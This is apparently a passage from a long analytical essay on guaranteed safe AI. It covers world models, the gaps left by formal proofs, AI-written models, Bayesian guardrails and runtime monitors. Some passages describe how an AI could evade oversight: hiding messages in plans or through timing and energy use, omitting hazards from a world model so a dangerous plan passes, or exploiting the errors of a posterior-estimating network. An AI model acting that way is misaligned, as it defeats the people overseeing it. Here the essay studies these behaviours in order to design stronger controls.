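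Requiring the world model to cover every relevant effect would rule out all these gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model doesn't have to be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI will operate. This is reasonable, because a battery model can ignore the colour of the walls. But somebody has to judge which effects are irrelevant, and no proof inside the model can confirm that judgement. A verifier can show that a plan is safe given the listed causes of blackouts, but evidence that the list includes every relevant cause has to come from elsewhere, such as experience with similar systems.

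### What happened to verified systems in use

The most relevant experience comes from software with machine-checked proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even when some crash or messages go missing. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

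| Where the fault lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The interface between verified code and the rest of the computer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| The verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the interface bugs were omissions. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network, but the network protocol they used can deliver a message twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's developers assumed that the computer would write each log entry to disk completely or not at all. If a server crashed halfway through writing an entry, it crashed again every time it tried to restart.

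One Verdi bug involved code that the tools had generated from a verified program. The code ran out of memory and crashed the leading server when another server, which had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, tried to catch up. The proof covered what the code computes but did not model how much memory it uses.

The other bugs weakened the proofs themselves. Two bugs in IronFleet's tools could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs. IronFleet's specification also did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that removes duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this gap and that their definition of correctness did not include the exactly-once requirement.

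The three systems were research prototypes and a small sample. Still, it is impressive that their protocols had no bugs, since Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs reported in mature unverified systems. The prototypes' 16 bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines of interface code, so the researchers knew where to aim further tests. Their testing tool detects 13 of them.

Compiler testing gave a similar result. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source code. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah described testing several C compilers by compiling randomly generated programs with each and comparing the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert, they found wrong output from a part that the proof did not cover, and a description of the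 processor's instructions that omitted a limit on the size of a number. After the developers fixed these problems, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no further wrong code from CompCert, while every other compiler they tested produced some.

The security proofs for the Wi-Fi standard WPA2 relied on a model of the protocol that left something out. Under WPA2, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK that leaves both properties intact. The attacker blocks the device's final message, so the access point resends the message before it, and the device installs the same key again and resets its packet counter. The device then encrypts new packets in the same way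 as old ones, which can reveal their contents. The proofs did not model when a device installs the key, so they could not rule out installing it twice.

The hardware model used in the seL4 kernel's proofs had a gap. In January 2018, researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in common processors. To save time, a processor carries out some instructions before it knows whether it should. If it should not have, it discards the results, but they leave traces in its cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can recover secrets by timing how long later reads take. The model left out these timing effects, as seL4's developers had said openly. The theorems were still true, but on processors with the Meltdown flaw a program could read memory that the kernel was supposed to protect. The developers had to add a defence that hides most of the kernel's memory while other programs run.

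The most encouraging result comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. Professional attackers first broke into a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt critical parts of the software with formal methods and used seL4 to separate those parts from the rest. The attackers were given the source code, six weeks, and access to the part of the helicopter's computer that ran the camera, but they could not break out of that part to reach the flight controls.

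Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) cites HACMS as proof that formal methods can eliminate exploitable bugs. That is a fair reading for attacks through software, but HACMS is weaker evidence about attacks that the engineers did not model, such as a false GPS signal. Ammann also notes that the work was very labour-intensive, though AI provers have since changed that.

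In these cases, the verified parts worked remarkably well, and the problems came from what the proofs left out. A gatekeeper's model of a physical system would probably leave out more. Engineers can learn from a network's manual that messages can arrive twice, and a processor's designers know that it has a cache, but nobody has a list of everything that can disable a hospital's battery.

### Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

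Cryptographic proofs are usually conditional. They show that anyone who could break a protocol quickly could also quickly solve some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. Nobody has proved that the problems in common use can't be solved quickly, but cryptographers believe they can't be, because many clever people have tried and failed.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so careful programming can't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell which proofs relied on the weakened mathematics. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards,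 designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

Any proof that relied on the weak mathematics is as valid as it was before the weaknesses became known. According to the statement, the weaknesses have always existed, so the assumption was false all along. A verifier could not have caught this, because the assumption was one of its inputs.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious attack on HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green observed in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can confirm an attack like the one on HAWK by running it, at least against a weaker version of the scheme. No comparable experiment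 can confirm that a scheme is secure. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Some of the most respected proofs in computer security therefore depend on the kind of testing that proponents of guaranteed safe AI consider too weak by itself.

Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware scheme relies on cryptographic tokens. An adversary can forge a token by solving a problem that people believed was hard, without proving a false theorem or breaking the laws of physics.

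### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, posted on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum in August 2024, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a comparable proof about a machine in the physical world. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so Dickson would expect to see some if they were remotely practical. Makers of self-driving cars have spent millions and use formal verification, but they don't guarantee that their cars won't crash. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of it.

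Dickson also argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, he wrote, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need to know the body's initial state, and a Google team's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

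Ammann replied on LessWrong in 2025 that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if the prediction is true, and it doesn't require complete data about the initial state. For viruses, she suggested comparing every protein that a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless. Each comparison involves only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. Because the test is meant to be cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

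This proposal answers the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do, but it leaves out some routes to harm. It covers only viruses that use their own proteins to enter human cells. It would miss a harmful sequence inserted directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a possibility Dickson had already mentioned. A virus that destroys rice crops would also pass the check. Each gap would need another model. Ammann offered the idea as an illustration and acknowledged that it was beyond current capabilities.

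Steve Omohundro avoided the problem differently in a comment under her post. He wrote that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which DNA sequences are safe. The machine would make only the sequences on the board's approved list. Unlike a list of banned sequences, this also excludes pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. Omissions from the list would mostly deprive researchers of useful sequences rather than endanger the public. Someone might still join several approved fragments into something harmful, but this is a much smaller gap. The drawback is that every new sequence has to wait for the board's approval.

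Omohundro also argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. The compiler tests support this claim for software. He added that a proof about the software is enough if attackers can reach the system only through its digital channels, but that protecting against physical attacks requires a model of the device and of what the attackers can do. Here, too, someone has to list the possible attacks.

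The dispute was partly about the word "guarantee". Dickson wrote that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of zero for AI in the physical world, and that engineers treat the figures they get from models as estimates. Martinez Suñe replied that guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow some probability of harm. He is right about the 2024 framework, though Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better. But a certified risk of 0.001 is still an estimate of the risk at the actual hospital, and it may be a bad one if the model leaves out heatwaves.

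Dickson's last challenge was to explain how a buyer with a perfect proof about a DNA machine would know that the machine on the bench matches it, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. He concluded that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann's answer was to tie each certificate to its system with cryptographic authentication, on hardware that people can trust. This can show that nobody has swapped the certificate or the software. The hardware would still need inspection, and after December 2026 its designers would also have to choose their cryptography carefully.

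Ammann's post also addressed the concern that an AI could hide messages in its plans. She proposed requiring a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the requirements. The hospital could ask for the cheapest safe schedule, with ties going to the earlier hours. Only one schedule would qualify, so the AI could only submit it or decline, which conveys at most one bit a day instead of 15. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice of plan can carry.

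This stops the AI from sending signals through the schedule itself, but the AI must then prove that no safe schedule is cheaper, which is harder than proving that one schedule is safe. One commenter said that an AI could also send signals by answering some questions faster or using more energy on them. Another doubted that the approach could handle human psychology. They also asked what share of economically valuable work has solutions that people can prove to be both safe and unique, but nobody in the exchange gave a figure.

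Ammann accepted other limits. She thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is a poor fit where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. She also excludes AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This restriction is sensible because such an AI could use routes that no human modeller knows, but developers may not notice when an AI gains this ability. The December findings concerned mathematics rather than physics, but they show that powerful models can help expose weaknesses that cryptographers had missed.

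The reply did not convince one commenter, evidently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had made similar criticisms in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He called the agenda "vaporware" and complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. He did not believe that anyone could build a cautious model that was still precise enough to be useful, and said he would love to see a demonstration. He wrote that monitoring a system for surprises was an excellent idea, but would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee.

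His remark about monitoring overlooks that the guarantee is relative to a model, and a monitor would check that model. The complaint about shifting between domains is stronger. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it. The large-scale software proofs of 2026 have since borne out Ammann's optimism about computer security. Hatfield-Dodds had also welcomed that goal, but did not consider it an AI safety agenda in itself. But the proofs do little to settle whether a useful model of a hospital, let alone an ecosystem, can be complete enough.

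Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One result is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are computationally intractable. For a gatekeeper, an omission from the model is more dangerous than a check that never finishes, because a check against the incomplete model still succeeds.

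### Does every safety method rest on assumptions?

Dalrymple and colleagues are right that no safety method is free of assumptions, so it would be unreasonable to reject world models just because they can be wrong. Ammann adds that guaranteed safe AI doesn't obviously need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

The supposed advantage of a world model is that it makes assumptions explicit, but this helps least with omissions. An auditor who reads that the line fails with probability 0.0001 can ask to see the records, but a model that leaves out temperature contains no statement about heat to dispute. Adding the statement "nothing else matters" would not give the auditor anything specific to check. Omissions are still somewhat easier to notice in a short list of variables than in a neural network with billions of parameters.

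Safety methods also differ in which assumptions they need. If engineers tested the hospital's battery every day for a year, they would probably find that it shuts down in hot weather, even if none of them had thought of temperature. A diesel generator in another building would protect the hospital against many battery faults that nobody has listed, as long as the same event doesn't disable both. Neither measure proves that the hospital is safe, but each can work when the model is incomplete.

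The lower the certified risk, the more reliable the assumptions behind it also need to be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the hospital's model lacks something important, and that the daily blackout risk would then be 0.1 instead of the certified 0.001. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.006. Certifying a risk ten times lower would reduce the overall risk only to about 0.005. Halving the chance of an omission would reduce it to about 0.0035, so this hospital would gain more from looking for missing causes than from a better proof.

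## When an AI builds the model

Looking for missing causes takes expertise and time, and under the proposals AI would supply much of both. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write an adequate world model by hand when they know or control the environment, as with an aircraft controller. They doubt a handwritten model would be accurate enough for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. In those cases, AI would have to write the model or learn it from data.

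Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA gave the job of building the world model to versions of a leading AI model, fine-tuned to translate between ordinary and formal language. They would extract data from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and images of charts, correct inconsistencies, and propose probabilistic model parts that fit the data. They would take equations from scientific papers or, failing that, conjecture models from data alone. Reviewers could question any part in a discussion thread, much as programmers review each other's code, and the AI would reply. ARIA later cancelled this strand of the programme, but under its revised thesis people and AI would still write models together.

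An AI-written model may be inaccurate, people may be unable to audit it, and it may depend on the same AI whose plans it is used to check. These are separate problems. For example, a neural simulator can be accurate but unreadable, and a short, readable program can contain a mistake that the planning AI also makes.

### How accurate AI-written models are

In most experiments, a language model writes a program, called a code world model, that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The program then runs without the language model. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect, replay and verify the program separately from the AI that wrote it.

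Planning with such a program can work much better than asking a language model to predict each step. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares the two in a simulated software project, where a planner gains points for shipping features and loses points for bugs. The planner scored 7.5 with an AI-written program, the same as with the true rules, but 0.0 with a language model's predictions. A simple rule that used no model scored 5.0. Some of that failure may come from language model replies that the software could not read.

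WorldCoder (2024) was an early system of this kind. A language model wrote candidate programs based on an agent's experience, and the system stored them in a tree and repeatedly chose one to improve. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to two-player games, including some with chance and hidden cards. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games and records of five matches of each. The records supplied automatic tests of whether Gemini's program predicted each move's result, and Gemini revised the program until the program passed or the attempts ran out.

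The researchers then tested the programs on 10,000 new moves per game. Gemini had written correct programs for all five games in which players see everything. In four of the five games with hidden information, its programs predicted at least 98 per cent of moves correctly. In the fifth, gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase, its program predicted only about three-quarters of moves correctly, even after 500 calls to Gemini.

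When the records also left out the hidden cards, the researchers could no longer test the predicted states directly. In gin rummy, Gemini's code for guessing the hidden events then matched the visible evidence in only about 10 per cent of new tests. The hospital's situation is closer to this one, because its engineers can't see inside the transformer.

These programs had complete written rules to work from. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, set a harder task, in which the language model received a general description of a setting and had to work out what each action requires and changes. It wrote its answer in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. On 101 test problems, the best of 16 models, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a valid file 72.3 per cent of the time, or 89.1 per cent with three chances to fix errors. Its score for the actions' preconditions was much lower, 57.6 out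 of 100 before corrections and 65.0 after. (This score, called F1, penalises both missing and superfluous items.)

The benchmark seems to give invalid files a score of zero. If so, files that were valid on the first attempt averaged about 80 on preconditions, while those that needed repair averaged about 44. The error messages were about syntax, so they helped the model produce a file that runs but did little to make its content correct. In a manual check of another model's files, Hu and colleagues found that most errors were missing preconditions or effects. A later system, *Agent2World* (2025), averaged 69.6 on this benchmark, compared with 60.1 for the earlier correction method.

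Newer language models write better code than the ones in these tests, but Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, found a problem that better coding alone does not solve. He used a small chess-like game with an added tie-break rule, under which the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides about 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. He asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the game as a program 20 times from rules that omitted the tie-break, and tested each program on about 40 random games.

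Nine of the 20 programs passed with 100 per cent accuracy. A planner that used them scored only 0.345 against an opponent that used the true rules, compared with about 0.5 for an even match. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and the planner scored 0.471.

If a rule affects a share *r* of random games, the probability that it affects none of *N* games is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For *r* = 0.025, this is 36 per cent with 40 games and 0.6 per cent with 200. More games therefore make the test better at rejecting a wrong program. They did not help the AI correct the program, because the OpenAI models Aguilar Martín tried never worked out the missing rule from examples, even when he chose examples that showed it.

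In the hospital example, the missing rule could be that extreme heat shuts down the battery. If one day in a hundred is that hot, there is about a two-in-three chance that 40 randomly chosen test days will include no such day. An AI working from a manual that doesn't mention heat could then write a program that omits the rule but passes every test.

### Bounding harm across many models

A single program does not show how uncertain its author was. An AI can instead learn a probability distribution over many models. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out how a guardrail could use such a distribution to limit harm. They call each candidate model a theory, and they compare the theories to a committee of wise people, where one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Relying on the most pessimistic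 member's estimate is always safe, but one implausible member could then block everything. The guardrail therefore also takes into account how plausible each theory is.

Each theory τ starts with a prior probability. After the AI has seen data *D*, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability:

P(τ | *D*) ∝ P(τ) × P(*D* | τ)

Suppose the hospital's transformer is either sound, with an hourly failure probability of 0.0001, or cracked, with 0.0005, and each theory has a prior probability of one half. The line would run for 2,000 hours without failing with probability 0.82 if the transformer is sound and 0.37 if it is cracked. After such a run, the posterior probabilities are 69 per cent for sound and 31 per cent for cracked.

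For each proposed plan, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It then adopts the prediction of the theory with the largest product. For the plan with five low-battery hours, the products are

- sound: 0.69 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00035
- cracked: 0.31 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.00078

The guardrail therefore acts as if the transformer were cracked and rejects the plan, because 0.0025 is above the limit of 0.001. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the probability of a crack falls to 1.8 per cent. The "sound" theory now has the larger product, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 0.0005 and allows the plan.

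Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data this method never underestimates the true risk. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the true theory has a prior above zero. Under these assumptions, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable and stays there. From then on, a rival theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. But the theorem gives no way to tell when that point has been reached. For example, a cracked transformer has a 0.7 per cent chance of running for 10,000 hours without failing, and if it did, the guardrail would pass a plan with five times the risk it calculated.

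Another version of the result drops the assumption that observations are independent, which is unrealistic for an AI whose actions affect what it sees. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate of the risk is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept. As long as the true theory is kept, the true risk is no higher than the guardrail's estimate.

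The proof resembles the argument for the battery certificate. If *W* is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, *W* never rises on average. A gambler whose money never rises on average has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever multiplying it by 100, and the same limit applies to *W*. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior.

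For the transformer, a δ of 1 per cent requires an α just under 0.005, so the "cracked" theory stays on the list until its posterior falls below about half a per cent. That takes about 13,200 hours, or 18 months, without a failure. The wait gets longer as the number of theories grows. With a million equally likely theories, α must be below one in a hundred million, so the guardrail has to account for many theories that are almost certainly false.

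Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions by refusing almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it refused few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the risk over all theories, so the experiment gives little reason to use the more complicated method.

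The bound also requires the true theory to be among those considered, and this is the hardest condition to meet outside a game. If heat affects the battery but every theory leaves this out, none of them is true. The posteriors still add up to 100 per cent, because Bayes' rule only compares the theories with each other, so the AI can become almost certain of a false theory.

Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Their other open problems include computing the posteriors and finding a cautious theory fast enough. A neural network would probably have to estimate the posteriors, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

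### Scientist AI

Bengio has since developed a broader proposal called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as an AI that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it could serve as a guardrail for an AI agent built by any method. Its answers can still affect the world, since a forecast can change the event it is about. If the AI had goals, it could pursue them by choosing its answers.

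*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to keep such goals from developing. One is to change how the training data represents claims. If a brochure states that a battery works in all weather, the data records that the manufacturer wrote this. The truth of the claim is a separate unknown, and the AI estimates its probability from all the evidence. The AI should then learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The paper sets out requirements for converting data this way but no finished method.

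The other change is that training never rewards the AI for what happens after it gives an answer. The AI learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers must not choose between versions based on the effects of each version's answers. An AI trained this way would have no incentive to approve one hospital schedule rather than another.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous AI anyway. To cause a disaster that takes many steps, the AI would have to underestimate the harm consistently across many questions. The paper argues that very few possible AIs would do this, even among those that are equally accurate, and that nothing in training would favour them. For illustration, if at most one in a million AIs at any given level of accuracy is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most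 one in 10,000. The paper argues that both the share and the multiplier are small, but such an argument is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

The bound does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It is also defined relative to the ideal posterior, not the real world, so it doesn't show whether the data is sufficient to recognise a hazard. A well-meaning AI that has never seen data about hot batteries could still leave heat out of its model. Scientist AI therefore mainly addresses the worry that the modelling AI has motives of its own.

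*AI and World Models* (2026) suggests adding an "Engineer AI", which would design each device along with a theory of it that is simple enough to use in proofs. Ordinary software would check the proofs, but an AI would still produce the world model.

### Whether people can audit the model

Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the world model, because everything the gatekeeper certifies depends on it. The audit could be manageable if the model is much simpler than the AI's policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong player's strategy. Dalrymple and colleagues add that stating the axioms of Euclidean geometry is much easier than writing a program that is good at proving theorems from them.

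However, people invented chess, so an auditor can check a model of it against the rulebook. There is no rulebook for a physical system such as an ecosystem, so an auditor may understand every line of a model that an AI conjectured from data without knowing whether the model is true. Short models are also easier to audit partly because they leave things out, and in the physical world the auditor has to judge whether those things matter.

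Ammann argues in the revised thesis that as AI provers do more proof search, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit these especially carefully. ARIA is funding tools that would show auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and let them switch between text and diagrams. The hope is that a small team could reliably check the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Ammann also refers readers to S. K. Lahiri's *Intent formalization* (2026), whose subtitle describes turning what someone wants into an exact statement as a "grand challenge" for reliable coding by AI agents.

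Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring models that an AI can translate into ordinary language and back with little change. This would help auditors who don't read formal languages. It would also expose some garbled statements, but not omissions, because a variable missing from the model will normally be missing from the translation too.

AI reviewers may be less helpful than they seem. Hu and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write planning models, then asked both people and Claude to look for errors in them. Agreement between the people and Claude was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who inspected the benchmark's own human-written descriptions agreed with one another more, at 0.82 on a similar scale. However, that task was easier, and two inspectors can agree because both missed the same error.

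A better test of auditors would be to plant known errors in a model and count how many they find. If they found 18 of 20, they would probably have found about 90 per cent of the real errors too, provided that those were equally easy to spot. That may well not be true of omissions, because whoever plants one has to think of the missing cause first, whereas a wrong number is easy to plant.

Dalrymple warned that if ARIA's methods were applied to crime or social outcomes, even a fully transparent model could contain hard-to-see bias in both its numbers and its structure. People affected by a model may notice errors that engineers miss, which is a good reason to publish the model. Dalrymple and colleagues count such outside scrutiny among the main benefits of their approach.

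### Whether the model is independent of the planner

In Dalrymple's original plan, the AI that helps write the world model, the AI that searches for proofs and the controller all start as copies of one leading AI model and then receive different training. This shared origin matters little for the prover, because the checker rejects invalid proofs, but there is no such checker for the world model. If the copies share a false belief, one can write it into the world model and another can base a plan on it, and the certificate will still be valid.

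AI models from different developers can make the same mistakes too. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), three language models used several existing methods to write code world models of a two-link robot arm. The state included the joint angles and the position of the fingertip. Every program moved the fingertip as if it were a free point in space, instead of calculating its position from the joints, and this made planning worse. A reviewer comparing the three models' programs would have found that they agreed on this point, and could have mistaken the agreement for evidence that they were right.

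An AI might also leave out the difficult parts of a world model and describe the result as complete. In the worst case, an AI trying to get a certain plan approved could leave out whatever made the plan dangerous, and the plan could then pass the proof checker with a valid proof.

Ammann's thesis lists this dependence among the programme's open questions. The approach assumes that AI can help a great deal without blind trust, but how much it can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is therefore monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and whether leading models are likely to remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This is an important concession, because part of the gatekeeper's original appeal was that it would work with an AI that nobody trusts or understands. That still holds for the AI that proposes the plans, but much less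 for the one that writes the model.

One remedy is to have several AIs write models separately and require each plan to be safe under all of them. An AI trying to get a dangerous plan through would then need the same gap in every model. But two AIs that learned from the same manuals could both leave out the same thing, such as heat. The robot arm example shows that using different language models is not enough. Giving the AIs different evidence would probably help more. For example, one could work from the physics of batteries and another from maintenance records. The drawback of requiring every model to agree is that the gatekeeper refuses any plan that fails under even one.

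Tests against known science would have caught the error in the robot arm model. The fingertip can never be further from the shoulder than the arm is long, and a model that treats the fingertip as a free-moving point can break that rule. Such checks take little effort and don't rely on another AI's judgment. They work less well for ecosystems and economies, where the established science is incomplete, which is partly why the proposals need AI most there.

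The choice of tests also matters. In a small game that Aguilar Martín built by hand, a flawed model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random matches. When he replaced one of those matches with one played by a trusted planner, 4 of 8,190 checks failed, exposing the flaw. The hospital could likewise test the situations that the AI's plans would create. If a schedule relies on the battery during a heatwave, engineers should test the battery in the heat before approving the schedule.

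Expert reviewers have worked with real equipment and know things that aren't in any manual. But they lose much of their independence if the AI that wrote the model also chooses which parts and examples they see. Someone else should choose, or a simple program could choose at random. Experts may also be less likely to think of a missing cause once they have read a plausible model without it. Before they see the AI's model, the hospital's engineers could therefore list everything that might disable the battery. This would take perhaps an afternoon, and any cause that appears only on their list would show where to question the model.

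## Checking the model against observations during operation

Even careful auditors will miss some errors in a world model, so the proposals add a defence for when the AI is running. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the AI if any appear. A program called a runtime monitor does this by comparing observations with what the model allows and raising an alarm when they disagree. A backup controller then takes over, as it does when a plan has no valid certificate.

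The certificate shows what to monitor. Dalrymple wants monitors to track the sensor readings and estimates that the safety proof relies on. For the hospital battery, the proof assumes that the supply line seldom fails, that recharging takes two hours, and that a full battery can power the hospital until engineers repair the line. Staff can time the recharging every day, so they would soon notice if that assumption were wrong. But unless they test the battery deliberately, they will learn whether it lasts long enough only when the line fails.

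### Deriving the monitor from the proof

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) present a method that checks whether a running system still behaves like the model in which engineers proved it safe. They point out that the simplest monitor, which would check the safety condition itself, would raise the alarm too late, for instance once a water tank had overflowed.

The main example is a tank whose controller sets the flow of water in or out and runs at least once every ε seconds. If the tank can hold *m* litres and now holds *x*, the model allows an inflow of at most (*m* − *x*)/ε litres per second, so the tank cannot overflow before the controller runs again. Engineers prove in advance that a controller following this rule never lets the tank overflow.

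During operation, the monitor takes two successive readings and checks whether the model could have gone from the first to the second. If *x*⁺ is the new level, *f* the flow and *t* the time between the readings, the check consists of a few comparisons:

- −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, where −1 is the fastest the tank can drain
- *x*⁺ = *x* + *f* × *t*
- 0 ≤ *t* ≤ ε, and neither level is below zero

As long as the monitor raises no alarm, every pair of readings has passed and the tank's whole history is one that the model allows. The proof covers all such histories, so it applies to the real tank, and the level was safe at every reading.

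Software derives these comparisons from the model by trying to prove that the model can get from any old reading to any new one. This is false in general, and the conditions that the software cannot prove become the monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes the last step as finishing the proof during operation, with real measurements in place of the variables. It is easy to make mistakes when writing such monitors by hand. For example, the tank's model sets a timer to zero at each turn, so an engineer might require *t* = 0, but the timer has advanced by the next reading.

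Mitsch and Platzer tried the method on five existing models, including ones for a tank, cruise control, European train control and a robot that avoids collisions. The safety proofs for these models range from 38 steps for the tank to 3,350 for the robot. Running a monitor takes little computation, because its running time grows only in proportion to the length of its formula.

Suppose the tank can hold 100 litres and now holds 97, and the controller runs every five seconds, so the largest permitted inflow is 0.6 litres per second. If the controller orders 0.8, the order fails the check before it reaches the valve, and a default action that engineers have proved safe replaces it. If the controller orders 0.5, the level should be 99.5 litres after five seconds. A reading of 99.8 means something is wrong with the model or the valve, but there is still time to close the inlet.

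If the controller had ordered 0.6 and the valve had let in 0.8, the tank would have overflowed before the next reading. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that the system could recover from such violations if the backup stepped in when they began, but the reading comes too late for that.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a check that looks ahead. Engineers state how far the real flow can differ from the order, say by 0.2 litres per second, and an order passes only if the tank would be safe even with that error. This lowers the largest permitted order from 0.6 to 0.4. If the error has no limit, no monitor that takes readings at intervals can guarantee safety.

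ModelPlex replaces the assumption that the model is exact with the assumption that its error between readings is bounded. This is a big improvement for a water tank, since the width of the pipe limits how much water can enter. Engineers also have to allow for imprecise sensors and clocks, because otherwise almost every reading would set off the alarm. They build these tolerances into the model and prove it safe again. Larger tolerances mean fewer false alarms, but the controller must leave more of the tank empty.

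### Main controller, monitor and backup

Engineers usually combine these parts using the simplex architecture. An unverified main controller runs the system, and a decision module switches to a verified backup when keeping the main controller active could become unsafe.

The module has to switch to the backup early because physical systems have momentum. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 807 feet per second, get more than 3,200 feet closer in two seconds. The module must therefore check that the backup could still recover after the main controller's next command, much as the battery's shield checks that there is still time to recharge.

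In the original version, someone has to prove the backup safe in advance, which is hard for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) ARIA's original thesis cites their method, which repeats four steps:

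1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a whole plan that starts with this command.
3. The decision module predicts what the plan would do. If the system would stay safe during the plan and for ever afterwards, the module carries out the command and stores the rest of the plan.
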